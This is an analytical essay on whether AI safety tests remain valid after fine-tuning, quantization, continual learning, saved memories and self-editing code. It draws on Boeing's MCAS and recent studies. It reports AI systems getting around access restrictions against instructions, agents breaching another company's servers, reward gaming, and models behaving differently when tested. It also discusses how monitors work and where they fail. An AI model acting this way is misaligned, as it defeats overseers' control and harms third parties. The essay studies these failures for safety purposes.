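The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It required both a high g-force and a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's safety assessment rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

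In 2016 flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, according to the September 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Low-speed flight doesn't produce high g-forces, so Boeing removed that condition. The stabilizer also has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. A single faulty angle sensor could now set off a much stronger MCAS, which could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

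The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the Inspector General they did not. The hazard rating stayed at "major". Indonesia's transport safety committee, which investigated the first of the two crashes that followed, noted in 2019 that a higher rating would have required Boeing to do a more rigorous failure analysis. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On each aircraft, false readings from a single sensor had repeatedly set off MCAS.

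Boeing also had reasons to make MCAS sound minor. According to notes of a 2013 meeting published by the House committee, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it as a revision of the existing speed-trim system.

This is a serious objection to proportionate retesting, because a wrong classification at the start undermines every later step. Once a reviewer has called a change minor, following the rules means skipping the analysis that would have exposed the mistake, and the paperwork looks complete. An AI company could make the same mistake without any dishonesty by describing a training run as "making the model warmer".

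Assessing a system part by part can also miss what the parts do together. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, reported that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. It recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, similarly describes how parts that engineers have verified separately can fail when combined because they rest on incompatible assumptions.

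### The reply

Defenders of the view can say that Boeing's mistake was to do the analysis badly. A reviewer who had listed the claims that depended on the 0.6-degree limit, or on the second signal, would have had to reopen the hazard assessment. Boeing might also have repeated every test on the final design and passed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the company's simulator tests of an unintended activation had left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, including a stall warning and conflicting alerts about speed and altitude.

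I find most of this convincing as an account of what happened, but it is too easy a defence of the method, because anyone can call an analysis improper after it has failed.

 

The defence is stronger if safeguards against misjudgement are in place beforehand. The reviewer can classify a change by the worst it could do if the reviewer is wrong, regardless of its purpose or length. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date can make the decision, and doubtful cases can count as major. Srivastava has similar rules for systems whose failure could do serious harm. The evidence can't come only from the team that built the system, and the business owner can't approve the release. But the table of consequences still takes the size of the change as given.

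An aircraft engineer could at least read the new limit of 2.5 degrees in a design document and compare it with the old one. Fine-tuning produces no figure for how much a model's behaviour has changed, so the reviewer has to measure the behaviour before deciding that the change is small. OpenAI could have rerun some of its dangerous-capability tests on the December 5 release of o1, including the long, instruction-heavy tasks that the extra training was most likely to affect, and published the old and new scores side by side.

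## The view that tests before release expire and must be backed by monitoring

The first two views assume that a person proposes each change, which gives the company a chance to retest or review. On the third view, the company often has no such chance, because a deployed system may collect memories, train on its users' reactions or rewrite parts of its own code. Even if it does none of these things, the world around it changes. People who hold this view conclude that a company has to monitor its system in use and keep the power to withdraw it.

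They can also argue that tests before release are too small to reliably catch rare failures. If a model fails dangerously on one request in 100,000, a company that sends it 3,000 test requests has about a 3% chance of seeing the failure. A service that handles a million daily requests will produce it about ten times a day. Few companies could run that many tests before release, but the extra traffic helps only if somebody notices the failures.

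### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) starts from the usual process, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. Because the weights are frozen, a test from March can still describe the model that people use in May. In continual learning, the model's weights keep changing while it serves users.

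The Initiative imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that passes its safety tests and then learns from programmers' reactions. Over six months, it might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it, because users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose and the model learns from their satisfaction. It might learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them.

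These are scenarios rather than measurements, and the Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models. But the coding company Cursor already does something close to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release new weights as often as every five hours.

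Cursor still tests each version for significant regressions before release, but its model Composer learned some bad habits from live traffic. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking users questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues say they caught this second habit through monitoring and then changed the reward. A coding assistant that asks too many questions does little harm, but a model could learn to stop refusing harmful requests in much the same way.

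Frequent updates also invalidate evidence that other people rely on. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning after release, describes the main drawback of such learning as "loss of certification". External sign-offs and customers' integration tests expire along with the developer's test results.

### Memory and saved skills

Many agents store notes on past tasks and read them before starting new ones. The Initiative considers changes that come from these notes easier to deal with than changes to a model's weights. A developer can delete a harmful note, but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

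In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found a case that deletion solves less neatly. They had agents built on seven models save notes from harmless web and household tasks, then gave the agents harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three benchmarks). On BrowserART, which tests web-browsing agents, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. A six-point rise in a single comparison could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for a rise in all 21.

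The researchers also checked whether the longer input alone was responsible. In a second experiment, the agents kept adding notes as they worked, and GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 51%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, close to the original 37%. The notes explained how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. None of the seven models recovered its original level of safety as the notes accumulated.

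A developer wouldn't find the harmful note by searching through these notes. Deleting all the notes should restore the earlier behaviour, since the weights never changed, but the agent would lose everything useful it had learned. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

Some agents save whole procedures, called skills. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private settings files to a team address, and to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard setup on a fresh copy of the code, and the agent sends that person's private settings to the same address.

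The researchers gave 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods a mix of malicious and ordinary tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 later did harm during ordinary tasks in a new session. Skill learning also improved the agents' ordinary work in 15 combinations, so a company that tracked only usefulness would often have seen an improvement. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, and the rates may differ with other models.

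Mao and colleagues then checked each skill when the agent wrote it and again when a later task retrieved it. On the agent where they tried this, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly recommends checking safety at each update and again when the agent reuses what it saved.

### An experiment with programs that rewrite themselves

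*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose code changes from one generation to the next. The study used small programs that decide whether an agent may carry out a protected action. In each generation, the same unchanged language model edited a program into two new versions, usually to make it run more efficiently.

The first program, called the founder, queried the permission service before every action. Each query cost 12 units, while looking up a permission's version number cost only one. An editor could save money by having the program store the answer and query again only when the version number changed. This worked under the original rules, and the programs passed the full set of tests.

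After four generations the researchers introduced rules that none of the earlier tests had included. In half the runs, a permission also depended on another grant further up a chain. If someone revoked that grant, the permission lapsed but its version number stayed the same, so a program that relied on the number kept acting without authority. In the other half, a resource could move to a higher security class than the permission covered, with no change to the permission.

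The experiment covered 72 histories, from three editor models, two rule changes and 12 random seeds for each pairing. When the rules changed, 22 of the 72 programs in use became unsafe, and GPT-5.6 Sol had written all 22. Another 21 made other errors, mostly by failing to do permitted work. All 72 founders still worked correctly.

Nobody had altered the 22 unsafe programs since they passed their tests, so a company following the strict rule would have had no reason to retest them. A change impact analysis would have helped only if someone had thought to report the new permission rule as a change. This is probably the strongest evidence for the third view, though it comes from small, artificial tasks.

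The researchers then let the histories run for six more generations. In each generation the system chose a "parent" program for the editor to revise and a program to deploy. Under four of the strategies, it made both choices from an archive of earlier versions, using either their old scores or fresh results on tests that covered the new rule. Over six generations, the 72 histories gave 432 parents and 432 deployed programs:

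| How the system chose the parent | How it chose the deployed program | Unsafe parents | Unsafe deployed programs | Histories unsafe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Old scores | 47 | 132 | 22 |
| New tests | Old scores | 0 | 132 | 22 |
| Old scores | New tests | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| New tests | New tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rechecking only the parent gave the editor a safe program to work from, but it didn't change which program was running, because the system still chose the deployed program by its old score. The cheap, unsafe programs had the best old scores, so the same 22 programs stayed in use for all six generations, resulting in the 132 unsafe deployments. When the system used old scores to choose both the parent and the deployed program, a repaired version that passed the current tests already existed in 123 of the 132 cases.

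Rechecking the deployed program solved the problem on these tests, even when the parent was unsafe. It required about 23% more test runs, but the programs still cost 36% less to run than the founder on average, excluding testing costs. On separate tests that combined events in new ways, two of the 72 final programs were unsafe when the system rechecked only the deployed program, and none were when it also rechecked the parent.

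The danger came from reusing old scores from the archive rather than from self-editing itself, since systems that kept editing the current program against the new tests repaired it quickly. Existing tools do reuse old scores. When Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories with parts of two published frameworks for evolving programs, 22 stayed unsafe through 100 rounds of editing, although every affected archive contained a correct program.

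A system can also detect a failure and do nothing about it. Some systems keep the current program whenever every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. In a comparison of 14 such cases, with no change of rules, keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the founder program made them all safe.

But returning to an earlier version is not always safe. For each of the 72 histories, the researchers took the most recent version that had passed the full set of old tests and ran it under the new permission rules. Twenty of these versions were unsafe, and another 15 made other errors. A company that plans to fall back on a tested version needs to check it again under current conditions, and to pause the system if no version passes.

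The researchers knew exactly when the rules changed and had new tests ready at once. A real company would first have to discover that something had changed, and the experiment doesn't show how well monitoring would detect it.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a more practical test of the view. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored its work. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the public instructions for the benchmark it was working on, spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access, and submitted its work to a public website.

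OpenAI's evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour, so the company paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to look at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI published no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

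By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI was using similar monitoring for customers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools by people outside the company and uses significant computing power. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop activity that looks unauthorised. Inside the company, the monitor pages people who can stop a job. New Astra models must pass alignment evaluations before internal use and go through a period of restricted access before more staff can use them as coding agents. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

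OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes narrower coverage. The monitor can stop some conversations automatically, but for others it only sends an alert, if the customer has set one up. It doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface. A business that relies on the monitor therefore needs to know which interface its software uses.

False alarms limit how much any such system can do. Suppose a monitor catches nine out of ten dangerous failures and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. On the service with a million requests a day, it would flag nine real failures and about a thousand harmless requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the checks will sometimes pause or stop legitimate work. If a company loosens the monitor to reduce these interruptions, it has made another late change and should check how many real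 failures the monitor now misses.

### Slow changes

A monitor that looks for dangerous actions may miss a gradual decline. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet model update, it occasionally ignores that instruction. The software reports no error, and weeks pass before anyone connects the change with falling customer satisfaction. The guide recommends running regression tests continuously while the system is in service. *RADE* pairs a fixed set of test questions with a fresh set that reflects changes in what users ask.

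Such tests produce noisy results because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much variation to expect by chance.

Kaplan also found that a model's settings can hide the effects of a change. He trained a small model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that tested only with reasoning on could miss the problem until an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

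Kaplan's readings of the model's internal activity moved steadily with the harmful share in both cases. This fits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's hope that developers might see damage inside a model before it affects the model's behaviour. But Kaplan tested only two small models, and outside evaluators usually can't see inside a company's model.

### Harm that a company cannot undo

Withdrawal works only while the company controls the system. If OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, it could stop distributing the file, but Together AI, Groq and everyone else with a copy could keep running it. OpenAI also cannot monitor private copies or stop their owners from fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to rely almost entirely on testing before release, including tests of what the model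 could do after other people modify it.

The model that submitted its work to a public website caused a mild version of the same problem. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a rival company's model. The leak did little harm because the method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but OpenAI couldn't have taken back a dangerous method either.

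Some harm also happens before anyone can respond. OpenAI took a weekend to recognise the problem with its GPT-4o update and start reversing it, and a faulty change to xAI's chatbot Grok stayed live for 16 hours. An agent may cause harm much faster. OpenAI's monitor does not hold actions back while it checks them, and its documentation warns that "A stopped request does not undo earlier actions." If an agent has already deleted a database or sent out private files, stopping the conversation prevents only further damage.

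In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents gained administrator control of several groups of the company's servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, the same day it published its account of the paused model, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings.

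This counts against treating monitoring as sufficient, because the warnings did not prevent the break-in. It doesn't clearly support relying on tests instead, since the harm happened during a test. OpenAI says, based on later testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. In response, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

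### Monitoring in addition to testing

Few supporters of this view would give up testing before release. OpenAI calls such testing essential, though it argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It also says that monitoring can't replace good alignment.

On this version of the view, how much a company must establish before release depends on the harm. A chatbot can give a thousand curt answers before anyone fixes it and do little harm, but a fix is no help once it has given someone working instructions for a biological weapon. Tests before release have to address harms that the company couldn't accept even once and those that would be over before it could react. Monitoring can deal with failures that the company could tolerate for a few hours or days. A company that relies on monitoring should be able to state how soon it would notice a failure and how quickly it could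 stop the system.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that evaluators report how long their results should remain valid. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learns in use, and re-evaluating the model if it drifts beyond a set limit from the version they tested. If a model learns from its interactions, constant testing may teach it to pass the tests rather than to be safe. The Initiative says none of its proposals is fully developed.

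## How far small changes to a model alter its behaviour

A company that relies on old test results after a small change assumes that the model still behaves nearly the same way. Researchers have checked this mostly on models with public weights, because they can retrain or compress such a model and compare it with the original. Fine-tuning on harmless data has often made models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Compressing a model through moderate quantization has usually had a smaller effect, but nobody can yet predict the exceptions.

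### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let its customers fine-tune. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5.

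Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it follow almost any harmful instruction. More surprisingly, models also became less safe when nobody was trying to make them so. One pass of training on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

The effect has also appeared in newer models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, another public instruction set. They ran each combination five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant in every case.

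How much more often the model complied with unsafe requests after training depended partly on chance. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, one copy of the Llama model complied with 73% of the unsafe requests and another with 82%, though their training differed only in the random seed. A company that repeats a training run with the same data and settings therefore can't assume that the second model is as safe as the one it tested.

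Both studies used only a couple of models and similar kinds of data, so they can't show how common the problem is. In a broader study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues used five harmless datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most runs used 1,600 examples and a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The researchers counted a model's refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

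The kind of data made a large difference. For the seven models in the main experiment, each with three seeds, the LoRA runs came out like this:

| Training data | Content | Runs that weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3 of 21 |
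| MedQA | Medical questions | 0 of 21 |

Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It still refused after training on 1,600 mathematics problems, but after 1,600 Alpaca examples it began its answer with advice on researching the bank's security. Compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points after training on Alpaca or Dolly, and by 15 after Code-Alpaca. Training all the weights raised compliance more than using LoRA did. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of two models on these three instruction sets, the resulting versions complied with between 41% and 84% of harmful requests.

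Harmless fine-tuning sometimes does little harm, but a company cannot reliably tell from the type of data when to expect this. In the table, mathematics and exam questions generally appear safe, with some exceptions. All three GSM8K failures came from one model, OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the same Llama model still refused nearly everything after GSM8K training.

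Results also conflict in the other direction. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca and found almost no harm. On a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help, its replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, averaged 1.13. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model on general or coding instructions, it complied with between 34% and 59% of harmful requests. The two papers measure harm differently, but a model that complied with a third of such requests would score well above 1.13. The training settings or the cleaning of the data may explain the difference, but neither paper tests this. When nearly identical experiments give such different results, a company planning an update can't learn much from a published result on a similar model and data.

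All these figures come from fine-tuning without a countermeasure. Fraser and colleagues, for instance, used versions of their datasets with no safety-related questions to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. A developer that mixes examples of good refusals into its training data may do better.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Neural networks often forget old skills when they learn new ones, and Qi and colleagues suggested early on that the same might happen to safety training. If so, a fine-tuned model might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

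Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a request is harmful. They trained probes for each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They took readings at the last word of the user's request and again just before the model started its answer.

At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in all 138 versions as in the originals, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals typically kept only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. The models still encoded whether a request was harmful, but less distinctly by the time they began to answer.

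This is fairly strong evidence against simple forgetting. It can't prove what causes the weaker refusals, because a probe shows what information a model carries, not what the model does with it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) takes a different approach and reaches a compatible conclusion, arguing that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the output-side mechanism that produces refusals. It also lists explanations from earlier work, including a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings and the shape of the function that training minimizes. Several of these could be true at once.

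One possible reason why training on ordinary instructions would disturb this mechanism is that a training set of helpful answers never shows the model refusing, as Wang, Hu and colleagues point out. If the model would have refused a harmless request and the data supply an answer, training pushes it towards complying, and this may also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

To test the idea, they added alarming keywords to harmless Alpaca instructions, so that Llama-3.1-8B often refused them, and kept the original harmless answers. They then trained the model on these pairs and sent it the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench:

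| Keywords added to each instruction | Training instructions refused beforehand | Harmful requests not refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four, all at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One, scattered | 33% | 11% |

The top two rows use the same keywords and the same answers, and the model refused about equally often at the start. Wang, Hu and colleagues think that when the keywords always come at the end, the model learns to ignore words in that position. When the keywords are scattered, it can't do this and becomes less inclined to refuse anything. They ran each condition only once, but this matters less here because the gap between the rows is 64 points, and the largest difference between seeds that Cao and colleagues saw was 26.

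Next, Wang, Hu and colleagues rewrote whole instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them. A standard content filter flagged none of the resulting examples. After training on them, three models had average harm scores between 2.1 and 2.8 on AdvBench, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 after training on plain Alpaca. The Llama-3.1-8B version refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions, up from 3.0% before the training, so someone using it for everyday work would probably not have noticed any change.

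The researchers designed this data to do damage, so the scores can't be used to predict the effect of a typical dataset. But a well-meaning developer could produce similar data. If users complain that a chatbot refuses too many innocent questions, the obvious fix is to collect those questions, write helpful answers and train the model on the pairs. This is a plausible late change, and it is close to the training that weakened these models.

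The theory also fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that a Llama model's safety fell only slightly when they trained it on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. The training data contained almost nothing that the model wouldn't have written anyway. But the theory doesn't easily explain the damage that plain Alpaca did in Cao and colleagues' experiment. Llama-3.1-8B refuses only about 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions before this training, so there is very little refusing for the training to undo.

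In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained a copy of a model on harmful data and recorded which way its weights moved, the "danger direction". They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. During this training, the weights drifted steadily in the danger direction, and an automated safety score fell from about 5 to below 1.

The score dropped only from 5 to 4 during the first and fastest part of the drift, then collapsed after the drift had slowed. If models generally tolerate some drift and then fail abruptly, the size of the latest update is a poor guide to its risk, because earlier updates may have used up most of the tolerance. This would be another reason to compare each version with the last fully tested one.

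It's not clear that the first steps of training are usually harmless. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps. A company that kept its training short would have avoided only part of the increase.

### Quality can improve while safety falls

Companies usually fine-tune a model to make it better at something, then check that it improved. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, show that this check can be misleading. They tested models that generate images from written descriptions, mostly Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their figures don't carry over directly to chatbots.

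One study compared eleven methods of stopping an image-generating model from producing nudity, violence and similar content. It then fine-tuned each protected model on harmless pictures, as someone might to adapt a model to classical sculpture or beach photography. Image quality improved for all eleven, and the pictures matched their descriptions at least as well as before.

How well safety survived fine-tuning depended on the method used to protect the model. The benchmark scores robustness from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that safety held up better. After full fine-tuning on general images, models protected by FMN and AdvUnlearn scored 0.149 and 0.159, while those protected by UCE and RECE scored 0.942 and 0.980. The scoring formula is nonlinear, so 0.159 doesn't mean that 84% of the safety was lost. The FMN and AdvUnlearn models improved far more than the RECE model on the standard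 measure of image quality, so a team choosing between these updates by image quality alone would have picked a less safe model.

The good results for RECE and UCE suggest that some ways of building in safety survive later training much better than others. The amount of training also made a difference. Most methods held up well under a light LoRA update, although AdvUnlearn did even worse than under full fine-tuning.

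### Quantization and Ferrara's stereotypes

Quantization doesn't train a model on new examples, so the model can't learn bad habits from it as it can from fine-tuning. But the quantized models in Ferrara's August 2026 article used stereotypes in 24% to 27% of their answers to open questions, while still passing short tests of refusals and of bias in multiple-choice answers. One of the open questions came from a landlord whose late-paying tenants included students and middle-aged people.

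The article gives no rate for the uncompressed model, and without one nobody can say whether compression was responsible. The paper behind it, Ferrara's *QuantiBias* (2026), has the missing figures. Ferrara put 320 open questions in eight languages to each version of Qwen3.6-27B, five times each, and had two AI judges from other companies look for stereotypes in the answers:

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Bits per weight | Stereotypes (Claude as judge) | Stereotypes (Gemini as judge) | Harmful requests refused | Unbiased multiple-choice answers |
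|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 29.5% | 27.1% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| "4-bit" | 5.24 | 30.5% | 26.3% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| "2-bit" | 2.79 | 31.9% | 28.8% | 98.4% | 95.9% |
| "1-bit" | 1.13 | 31.3% | 25.4% | 98.8% | 88.1% |

The original model gave stereotyped answers about as often as the compressed ones, so compression did not cause the one-in-four rate. The rate rose slightly at lower precision with Claude as judge, but showed no steady trend with Gemini. Ferrara had decided to count only rises of at least three points with a margin of error that excluded zero, and no version met that standard on these questions. He had already conceded in the article that his claim of a rise with compression was the less certain one.

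Only his complaint about the tests holds up. A model can refuse 99% of harmful requests and still stereotype people in a quarter of its open answers, and the short tests won't reveal the stereotyping. But the model had this fault before anyone compressed it, so the finding is a reason to test more kinds of behaviour and gives little evidence of how far a late change alters a model.

A second benchmark, CEB, does show harm from extreme compression. The model continues an article from a given opening, and the judges again look for stereotypes. With Claude as judge, the rate of stereotyping was 7.8% for the original Qwen and 29.8% for the 1-bit version, which uses a different compression method from the others. For another model, Gemma-4-31B, the rate rose from 28.2% to 45.1% at 2.2 bits per weight. Many of the compressed Gemma's answers hit the length limit. Among the answers that finished,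 the rate was 38.6%. With Gemini as judge, the rate also rose for both models, though the increase for Gemma was much smaller.

On the same benchmark, Ferrara counted how often both judges agreed that an answer challenged or declined the stereotype. That share fell by 30.5 points for the 1-bit Qwen, but it stayed within three points of the original in every version of either model with at least four bits per weight. For these two models, the compression levels that companies commonly use seem to have done little harm.

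### Four-bit copies of smaller models

The evidence is less reassuring for small models, which people often run on phones and laptops. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies and got a different result for each.

Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and with 34.8% when compressed to four bits. The compressed model's refusal rate for harmless requests written like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so compression had made it more likely to refuse that style of writing without making it better at recognising harm.

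Kaya gave Qwen2.5-3B the first few words of a compliant answer and let it continue. The model produced harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at four bits, according to an automated judge. When Kaya labelled the outputs blind, the rise was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift on either test.

The shifts in behaviour came from the particular pattern of rounding errors and not just from their size. Kaya made copies whose weights were off by as much as in the 4-bit version, but with the errors shuffled or replaced by random noise. On average, these copies behaved almost like the original. When Kaya doubled the real rounding errors, the shifts grew, and when he reversed their sign, the shifts seemed to reverse as well.

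The size of a change to a model's weights is an unreliable guide to its effect on behaviour. A copy of Llama with only half the rounding error scored almost the same on a standard measure of text prediction, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was 5.8 points lower. The popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M did not shift the behaviour of Llama or Qwen2.5-3B, but another format with the same number of bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B's. A label such as "4-bit" is therefore too imprecise to justify applying one build's test results to another. The label can also be inaccurate, as with Ferrara's "2-bit" file, which he measured at 2.79 bits per weight.

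### The reversed reward sign

A few characters of code can change a model more than any of this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an accident during early work on training models with human ratings. The researchers wanted a model to continue text in a positive tone. People rated sample continuations, and a second model learned to predict the ratings. The predicted rating, r, was the reward.

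A model trained only to maximize a reward may drift into strange text that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty, K, for moving away from the original model's way of writing. In simplified form, training maximized r − βK, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and together the two reversals still kept the text close to natural language. Training in effect maximised −r − βK, where r is the reward and βK the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. The researchers had told their raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the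 opening was innocent.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed the fault in their own research only after training had finished. They never released the model. They suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which would let any rater who saw something wrong stop the training. Four years earlier, Yampolskiy had imagined an attacker causing much the same fault by flipping one sign in a system's goal.

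The story is a good argument against judging a change by the number of lines edited. It is weaker evidence that such faults reach the public, because anyone who read a single output would have seen the problem. The risk is greater when a company combines several rewards and the sign of just one is reversed, since the model might then get worse in one respect and still look fine in the rest.

### A way to tell which changes are small

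A company can't predict how a change will affect behaviour from the amount of data, how far the weights move or the length of the code, so it has to measure behaviour. The most useful measurement is a paired comparison like Kaya's, in which both versions answer the same prompts and the tester sorts the prompts by what changed.

Of the 400 jailbreaks that Kaya sent to Llama-3.2-3B, 54 worked on the original but not on the 4-bit copy, and 13 worked on the copy but not on the original. Overall, 41 fewer jailbreaks worked on the copy, or about 10% of the total. The 13 matter more to a safety team because an attacker could use them against the copy, and tests of the original model could not have revealed them.

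These counts also sharpen the drift figure from *RADE*, the share of all requests with a different outcome. Let b be the share of requests that were safe before the change and unsafe after it, and f the share that went the other way. The new failure rate is then

q = p − f + b,

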